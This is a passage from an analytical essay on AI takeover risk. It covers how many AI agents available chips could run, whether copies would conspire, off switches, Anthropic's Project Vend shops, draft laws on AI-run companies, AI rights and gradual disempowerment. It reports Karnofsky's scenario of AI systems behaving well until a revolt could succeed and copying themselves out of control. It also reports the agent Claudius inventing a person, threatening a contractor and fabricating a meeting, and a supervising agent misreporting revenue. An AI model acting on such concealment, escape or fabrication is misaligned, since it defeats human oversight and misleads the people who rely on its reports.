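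Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model, which anyone can download and run. The model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. A session of 8,000 tokens adds about 0.28 gigabytes, so one of 128,000 tokens adds about 4.5. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and about 4,500 of the longer sessions, or 63 per chip. The chips also have to process the text quickly enough, which is much harder for long sessions. The same analysis found that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second for the short sessions but only 500 million for the long ones.

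In an Nvidia benchmark, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Li and Bye estimate 1.9 billion concurrent agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, which would take about 33 million GB300s at 57.5 agents per chip. If they used a similar chip count, 33 to 171 million frontier agents is only one to five per chip.

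The choice of model therefore matters more than the forecast of chip production. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the same hardware could run 30 to 60 million agents if all of them used Claude Fable 5. The range is wide partly because companies keep the size and design of their best models secret. Epoch AI had to draw on the hourly cost of an agent's work as well as benchmarks.

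Running nonstop, 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But reaching these totals would require every chip to run agents, leaving none to train new models, and slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. If only that share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million of them, which would still work as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees.

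There may not be enough demand for even that many agents. At current prices, the 20% would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and no company of their size has ever grown faster. Falling prices could close some of the gap by creating demand. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year.

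The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it increased 4.6 times while raw computing capacity increased 2.6 times. The number of agents may not grow as much, since companies can use the extra capacity to run larger models instead.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Counting AGIs* quotes the passage, in which he expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people. Measured in hours of work, that is similar to Epoch AI's estimate.

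They describe different populations, though. Amodei's geniuses are all copies of one model on one company's computers, while Epoch AI's agents would be spread across the world's chips and belong to competing companies. Li and Bye also count sessions of today's models, which still fall short of a good employee on much ordinary work. And a country has a government that can raise an army or sign a treaty on behalf of its people, while neither calculation shows that a hundred million AI agents would have anything like it.

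### Would the copies act as one?

Large groups have often had very little power. According to Herodotus, seven helots, the serfs who farmed Sparta's land, went with each Spartan soldier to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Despite their numbers and at least one great revolt, many helots became free only when a Theban army invaded more than a century later. The Spartans had the weapons and worked hard to stop the helots from organising.

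Karnofsky deals with this problem by assuming that people consistently build AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", then asks who would win. He leaves whether AI systems would actually do this to other posts. His argument therefore shows at most that a united AI population would be dangerous.

If an agent is a system with goals and its own understanding of its situation, a million sessions are a million agents. One may be correcting a shop's sales report while another drafts a contract, and neither needs information about the other. Two copies of the same model could negotiate with each other, one for the buyer of a house and one for the seller.

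But all copies come from the same training, so they are likely to have much the same final goals. Whether this unites them depends on what the goals are. If every copy wanted the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, none of them would care which copy made them, so they would have good reason to help each other. If every copy wanted a high score on its own test, they would have the same kind of goal but could still compete with each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have this more selfish kind of goal.

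Copies of an AI agent would have an advantage over human rebels because they could predict one another better. A helot who was thinking of revolting had to guess whether his neighbours would join in or inform on him. An AI agent could use what it would do in another copy's place as decent evidence of what that copy would do, though not as proof, because a model's behaviour can change with its instructions and with what it has just read. The similarity also helps the people in charge, since a weakness they find in one copy is probably present in all the others.

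Agents that want to cooperate may still do it badly. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. A hundred million agents with a political aim would face the same difficulty, so they might be much less than a hundred times as effective as one million.

A conspiracy wouldn't need all of them. One agent in a thousand, out of 33 million, is still 33,000, and much smaller forces have conquered empires. But every member is another chance of exposure. If each of n agents independently gives the plan away with probability p, then

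P(the plan stays secret) = (1 − p)^n

Even if each of 33,000 agents has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan, it has about a 4% chance of staying secret. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently. Copies of one model might all keep quiet or all confess, so the real chance could be much higher or lower. This makes a conspiracy among copies harder to predict than one among people.

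### Who owns the chips, and who can switch them off

Companies own the chips that AI agents run on, and the owner is often not the company that trained the model. Cloud providers own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Those two developers and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If one company's model ran on a tenth of the hardware in the 2027 estimate, it would run as 3 to 17 million agents, and either the developer or the cloud provider could stop them.

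OpenAI's 11-day pause showed that a company can halt its own systems. But the pause applied only to training and evaluation, and switching off agents that hospitals, banks and governments rely on every day would be much more disruptive.

Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would hinder hostile AI systems, but it doesn't reassure him much. He thinks a large population of them would probably find computers that people couldn't or wouldn't turn off, either by winning human allies or by appearing to do their normal work. They wouldn't have to multiply in secret, because people would create most of them for profit and give them important jobs. Until a revolt looked likely to succeed, the systems would have a strong incentive to behave well. He compares this with human revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

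Karnofsky also doesn't think it would be enough to run only a few human-level systems. The world would still be full of computers that could run more, and a system that escaped and gained access to some of them could copy itself.

These replies are plausible for a society that already depends on AI for most of its work, but weaker for the years before that. Karnofsky himself notes that if the systems' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the relatively few places that house most of the servers. The agents would therefore have to keep their plan secret until they had somewhere safe to run, while people were watching them closely and could still switch them off without serious disruption.

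Other people expect a balance of power to protect humanity, because many companies and governments will have capable AI and any system that tried to seize control would face all the others. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable answer to fears that one country or company will use AI to dominate the rest. But he thinks it fails if AI systems have goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate with each other, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI relative to that of humanity.

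That reply requires much more cooperation among AI systems than the case of a million identical copies does. Systems from rival companies are trained differently, so their goals might conflict with each other's as well as with ours, and people could then use some of them to monitor the rest. But rivalry among AI systems protects people only if some of the stronger ones are on the human side. Cortés had to fight another Spanish force during his campaign, but he still took Tenochtitlán.

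## Businesses run by AI: a shop experiment and two draft laws

People and companies own the chips, bank accounts and contracts behind today's AI agents. In Karnofsky's forecast, AI systems earn money and use it to rent more computers. This assumes that they will be good at business and have some way to keep what they earn. Researchers have been testing the first assumption since early 2025 by letting AI agents run real shops. The second depends on the law, which Argentina's government and officials in the US state of Delaware want to change.

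### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a little fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The researchers named the agent Claudius, told it to make a profit, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

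Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because a model can't process months of shop records at once. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for dangerous items, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when the six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they made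 up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security explained the episode as a prank. Anthropic doesn't know what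 caused the behavior.

The company suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. That is a problem for the simplest version of step 4, that AI agents tend to gain power, because Claudius had an explicit reason to build up money and a habit from training got in the way. Thorstad's point that agents usually have several goals at once seems to apply here, although a tendency to give discounts is not a moral commitment.

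### A boss, a checklist and illegal onions

A second report from Anthropic, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months after the company moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got a web browser and software for tracking customers, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It still had to ask a human before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

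To stop Claudius giving things away, the researchers added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other about "eternal transcendence" instead of the shop. They ran on the same model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Using copies of the same model to supervise AI agents could cause the same trouble elsewhere.

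A checklist helped more. Claudius now had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so its prices went up and its promises became more realistic.

Both agents were still easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them about a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself, and the humans had to give it back to Cash. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, and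 that it went bankrupt.

The shop clearly got better, but it's hard to know why. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers were also getting tired of asking for discounts.

### Shops and start-ups in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. In mid-April 2026 Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, started managing a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs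 thought that Mona lost track of old orders when they dropped out of the text the model could read. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

A second agent, Luna, got $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop was still losing money in September. By then Luna had also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own policy and acted only after being reminded of it, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

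Luna, the shop's AI manager, can dismiss staff, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote, adding "For now." Luna has roughly the authority of a branch manager, and the owner can take it back at any time.

Andon Labs' latest test compared three leading models. Each ran five online businesses without human help, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money.

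| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing almost nothing. Fable sold mainly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, and spent heavily on advertising. Its five businesses earned $698 and lost about $1,015, so they must have spent about $1,710. Only 1.7% of clicks on its adverts led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same adverts would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. These figures leave out the cost of running the models. The businesses also had only three days, and few human founders make a profit that quickly.

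AI models have not done much better in longer tests. In a simulated company where the agent sets prices, marketing and budgets, only three models finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and a program that followed fixed rules beat them all. The most positive report comes from a co-founder of Andon Labs, who told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office now does well.

So AI agents can't yet reliably make money on their own. I wouldn't assume this will last, because Claudius went from steady losses to rare ones within a year. The agents also had trouble with sign-up forms and terms of service, which better salesmanship won't solve. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. The forms were written on the assumption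 that the customer is human, and company law is based on much the same assumption.

### Legal persons that aren't human

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A legal person doesn't have to be an agent. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and human guardians speak for it. Claudius was an agent but not a legal person, so it couldn't own property. A corporation is a legal person and, if Christian List is right, also an agent.

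Corporations are therefore the closest precedent for non-human agents with power. The most powerful was probably the East India Company, which in the early 1800s governed much of India and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament passed its first major law to control the company in 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. A legislature can evidently take power back from a non-human agent, but in this case it took 85 years.

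The company also couldn't do anything without people. Its clerks could leak letters, its soldiers could mutiny (many did in 1857), and its directors grew old and died. If an AI agent ran a company with machines and other software, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders.

People disagree about whether such a company could exist under current law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that a gap in American law already allows it. A person could set up a limited liability company (LLC), write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC itself because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, according to Government Technology. Both could be right, since Bayern's scheme needs a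 human to set up the company.

### Argentina's company without shareholders

Argentine law requires a company to have persons, either humans or entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite company law, which includes a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and it wouldn't need human shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human would still be liable for its debts.

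An ordinary shareholder can collect profits and normally loses no more than the original investment. In an Argentine company with no shareholders, the human would be exposed to the losses but nobody would own the profits, so the company would presumably have to pay someone to take the risk. The profits would stay in a company run by an AI agent, which comes close to letting an AI system own property, even if the law is never worded that way. In early July the bill was still before Congress.

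### Delaware's company with an AI manager

More than a million businesses register in Delaware, so its company law matters far beyond the state. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware House of Representatives draft dated 2 June, proposes a legal form called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The company would be the legal person. It could hold property, sue and be sued, and do whatever its stated purpose required, except banking. An AI agent would manage the business and keep a signed record of all the agent's actions.

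Each AIC would have exactly one owner. During the trial, the owner would have to be an existing Delaware entity, such as a corporation, with a named human as its contact. The owner could retrain or replace the agent, read every record, and dissolve the company at any time, keeping whatever remained after its debts were paid. The agent would own nothing, and only the owner could sue in the company's name.

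The company alone would be liable for its debts as long as it had enough capital. Among other things, this means that

A > L + M

where A is the company's total assets, L its liabilities (including possible ones, such as a pending lawsuit) and M a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Suppose M is $100,000. A company with assets of $180,000 and debts of $50,000 passes the test. If a customer then sues and the claim adds $60,000 to L, the company needs more than $210,000, and the owner has to pay in just over $30,000. Creditors could enforce that duty. Ordinary shareholders don't usually have to top up a company in this way, so the owner's protection would be weaker than it first appears. An owner would also be liable for using the company to commit fraud, or for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its purpose.

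The drafters avoid the question of whether software can know or intend anything. A court would presume that the agent knew any fact it could derive from its training, and that it intended any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. Velasquez's "as-if" intentions would be enough. An AI shopkeeper trained on much of the internet could hardly claim not to know about the onion law.

The trial, or "sandbox", would be narrow. A committee would approve each company and could exempt it from particular rules, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. A test could last up to 24 months, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after becoming law. The companies could test their services only on other businesses and organisations, so Luna's shop, which sells to the public, wouldn't qualify. The owner would have to swear that it could switch the agent off, and an official could suspend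 the trial at once.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, supports the proposal. It argues that a legal form gives people a defined target for responsibility and damages, and makes the agent's conduct traceable. The records would help, but people harmed by an agent can often sue whoever deployed it, who might have more money than a new company with limited capital. John Nay runs Norm Ai, an AI company. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the scheme co-wrote the commentary with the founder of the firm building it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would also chair the committee.

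Spotlight Delaware reports that the legislation came from a state committee studying business uses of AI. The June draft had no sponsor or bill number and would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. In mid-July its backers were still presenting it as a proposal.

### Money, politics and companies that copy themselves

Harari warned in June 2026 that legal personhood would give AI access to financial and political systems. A legal person can open bank accounts, borrow and buy shares. In the United States, corporations can't vote, but since 2010 they have been free to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising as long as they don't coordinate it with a candidate. An AI agent that controlled a company's budget could do the same, perhaps simply because lower taxes would help it meet its profit target.

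Researchers have also warned that AI-run companies could copy themselves to avoid liability. Human owners already limit their liability by splitting a business into several companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a pedestrian was hit by a taxi whose owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each. The cab's corporation had little beyond the minimum insurance, and the court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts as the pedestrian had stated them. An AI-run company could go further by moving its money and a copy of its software into a new company before a court ruled against it. Courts can often reverse such transfers, but somebody has to find the money first, and software can set up new companies faster than lawyers can sue them.

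Delaware's draft has some defences against this. Each company would need the committee's approval, cash in the bank and a registered agent with a human in the office during working hours. An AIC couldn't own another AIC. The draft doesn't expressly stop one from owning an ordinary LLC that owns another AIC, though the committee could refuse to approve this. These checks would be much less effective if another jurisdiction offered a cheaper and quicker version. The law professor Lynn LoPucki made this argument in 2018, pointing out that companies can move easily and that governments compete to register them.

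Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that fully autonomous corporations may need a global ban. A ban in one country would mostly send them elsewhere. In practice, it would be hard to tell which companies are autonomous. A company could pay a human director to sign whatever the AI agent recommended, and from outside it would look like thousands of others.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. The three laws may do little about Delaware's plan, because an AIC is legally a company with an AI manager rather than an AI system, and American states usually let companies from other states do business. The Ohio bill addresses the plan more directly because it covers the manager's job.

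### Would property keep the peace?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the opposite view in their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, for the sake of human safety rather than the AI's welfare.

They start from a world in which AI systems have goals that conflict with ours and no rights. People can switch a system off, retrain it or take whatever it has produced, and the system can expect them to do so. Both sides therefore have a reason to strike first. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate the structure of the problem. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

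| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 (with trade: 5, 5) | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets them 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be harmed wouldn't change much, but that contracts and property would, because each side could then earn something from the other that it would lose by attacking. If trade is worth 2 to each side, each gets 5 from peace, and neither can gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

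The bottom right cell doesn't go away, however. A side that expects an attack should still attack, since 1 beats 0. Let T be the value of trade and p the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Peace is then the better choice when

p(3 + T) > 4p + (1 − p), or p > 1/T

Each side has to think the chance of peace is above one in two if T is 2, but only above one in ten if T is 10. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small deals whose value can add up over a long time. If each year's trade is worth 0.2 and each side values every later year at 90% of the one before, the total is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.

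The argument weakens if T shrinks, which could happen as AI systems come to depend less on human labour. It also depends on the AI's goals. An agent that cares only about its score on a test has little use for money next year, and Claudius gave its money away to anyone who asked. Trade can restrain only an agent with plans that money would help, and people have most reason to fear that kind of agent.

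Property deters an AI from attacking only if the AI trusts that it will keep the property, and the people who grant property can usually take it away. Delaware's legislature could amend or repeal its Act at any time, and the agent would own no property under the Act anyway. The Delaware plan therefore offers almost none of the safety benefit Salib and Goldstein have in mind. Argentina's plan would come closer to providing it, since no shareholder would have a claim on the company's money.

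The most serious problem is that trade can change the other numbers in the table. The East India Company traded in India for more than a century before it conquered Bengal, and the profits helped pay for its army. An AI system with property rights could grow rich peacefully until an attack was worth more to it than 5. Salib and Goldstein could answer that people would grow richer too, and that a system with no rights has less to lose from attacking today. Both points are fair, but the second applies most strongly to a system that could already win, and no current system is close to that.

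Even a lasting peace wouldn't settle who holds power. An AI-run company that kept its contracts and paid its debts could still come to own most of a country's farmland, and the farmers who rented it would have no legal grounds to object.

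## Losing power without a takeover: the gradual disempowerment scenario

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its whole civilisation peacefully and legally, just as an AI-run company might buy up farmland. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer what happens to them, and a takeover is only one way this can happen.

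The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures often give people roughly what they want. This is partly because people vote and choose where to shop, and partly because these systems need people to function. Factories need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI could remove it by doing the same work better or more cheaply. Voting and shopping would then count for less too, because people would have less money to spend and fewer ways to resist a government that ignored them.

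Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI system wanted power and every agent did exactly what its employer asked, so most doubts about instrumental convergence don't apply to it. But it requires AI that can replace people at nearly everything, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress towards such AI.

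### An economy that needs fewer people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of output at around 60%. The two are connected because people buy coffee with their wages, and producing that coffee requires paying farmers, lorry drivers and baristas.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left harder ones to people. AI might both do a calculation and decide which calculation is needed, which a person using a calculator still has to do. Companies would have reasons to switch to AI even if they wanted to keep their staff, since they can copy a model in minutes but need years to train an expert. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software, and a company that waits for human approval may lose to a rival that doesn't. Students might stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which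 would make replacement more likely.

A small invented economy shows what this could do to incomes. Suppose that workers receive 60% of the value of whatever part of the work they still do, and that the owners of the AI systems and other capital receive the rest. If total output is Y and AI does a share a of the work, then

workers' pay = 0.6 × (1 − a) × Y

| Stage | Output | AI's share of the work | Workers' pay | Workers' share of income | Owners' income |
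|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0% | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Early | 150 | 20% | 72 | 48% | 78 |
| Middle | 300 | 60% | 72 | 24% | 228 |
| Late | 600 | 95% | 18 | 3% | 582 |

Pay rises at first, because output grows faster than the human share of the work shrinks. It then collapses before AI does all the work, as in a simulated path that Kulveit and colleagues include. Once AI does 95% of the work, output would have to reach 20 times its original level, rather than six times, to keep pay at 60.

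Kulveit and colleagues call the change from the early to the middle stage "relative disempowerment". Workers are no poorer, but they have half as much say in what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. This could start with land and energy, because growth doesn't create more land, and people with 24% of all income can afford much less of it than people with 60%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to survive, without any single system intending it.

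The loss of income is easy to fix in principle. In the late stage, a tax of about 7% on the owners' income of 582 would bring workers back up to 60. Whether people would still have any power is harder to tell, because the table shows who does the work and who gets the money, but not who owns the AI systems or decides what they do. If every citizen owned an equal share of the systems, the average citizen in the late stage would be six times as rich as at the start. If fifty people owned them, everyone else would depend on those fifty or on payments funded by taxes. In either case, the owners might leave all the decisions to an AI manager.

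### Why the American figures don't show this yet

Labour's share of national income is the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that the official US figure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). In December, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported that, by a different measure, workers' combined income had fallen below half of GDP for the first time since 1929.

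The fall in labour's share does not by itself show that the United States is moving from the start of the table to the early stage, because it began long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The official share was 63.9% in early 2000 and has since fallen eleven points, about ten of them by the middle of 2025. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that labour's share in 2022 was already the lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026).

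Analysts also offer explanations other than AI for the fall in US workers' share of income. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He traces them to a decade of automation, to capital spending, and to companies that hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back.

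People haven't stopped working, either. In preliminary third-quarter figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked grew by 0.1%. AI could still be replacing people in particular jobs, but mass replacement would make hours worked fall.

Even if AI caused a steep fall in labour's share of income, that would mostly be evidence about who gets the money. Rising profits still go largely to human shareholders, and human directors still run the companies. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and counting how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. Those measures would be much better evidence of whether AI is gaining power. Americans kept the vote while labour's share fell by eleven points, so people don't automatically lose political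 power when their share of income shrinks.

### Governments without taxpayers or soldiers

Governments have needed their citizens' money, work and willingness to fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, suggest what happens when the need is weaker. Their governments don't have to tax the population and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

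In the invented economy, a flat 30% income tax would raise 30 at the start, 18 of it from workers. In the late stage it would raise 180, only 5.4 of it from workers. The government would have six times as much revenue, but the share paid by workers would have fallen from 60% to 3%.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In December 1989, Romania's army changed sides and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. A police force of obedient machines might never change sides, and the same technology could help a government detect a protest before it began.

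Norway is a counterexample. It has been rich in oil for about half a century and is still one of the world's most secure democracies, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as soldiers and officials, so its experience reflects only part of what AI might change.

People can also be useful and still be treated badly. Plantation owners in the Caribbean depended entirely on the people they enslaved and treated them atrociously. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need. The enslaved people of Haiti eventually withheld their labor in a revolt that began in 1791 and ended in independence. If AI could do people's work, they would gain no power by refusing to do it.

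### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as competing to spread. Until now, these have needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can become, because ideas that leave too few followers die out. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems can already write and recommend cultural works, and they increasingly read them, so a set of ideas might one day thrive without doing its human followers any good.

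Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm is small. Sydney also shows less independence from humans than they need for their argument, because it spread mainly through people who found it fascinating.

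Their comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America is more convincing. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, but their cultures have little influence on the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, but people would find it harder to change their culture's direction.

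### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between states, markets and public opinion through the same connections that might be expected to contain it. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains both, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking.

Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI agents and makes much larger profits. It can spend some of those profits on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes AI managers seem normal. The government collects more tax from such companies than from ordinary workers, so it has less reason to refuse the looser rules. Voters who might object get much of their news through these companies' products. Other businesses then find it easier to replace their staff, and the cycle repeats with more money for lobbying and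 advertising.

Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. The 7% tax restores people's incomes, but it makes workers depend on payments from a government that used to depend on their money. The government could then threaten to cut those payments in a region that voted against it. Similarly, a state that protects people from AI propaganda gains power over what they read. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They add that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

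The process might still be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating work to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have real decision rights, a substitute for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The feedback loops could weaken all three, but how quickly depends on the loops' strength, which *Gradual Disempowerment* establishes less clearly than their direction.

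### Does AI's gain have to be humanity's loss?

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) shows that humans don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, because "power" can mean two things. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

Total power-to can grow. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years to pursue their own plans. Power-over is always power over someone, though that person may not be worse off. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who runs the team's training with the players' consent and for their benefit. Instrumental convergence predicts that AI agents would seek power-to, because it concerns whatever is useful for many goals. An argument that humans will lose power therefore needs further premises.

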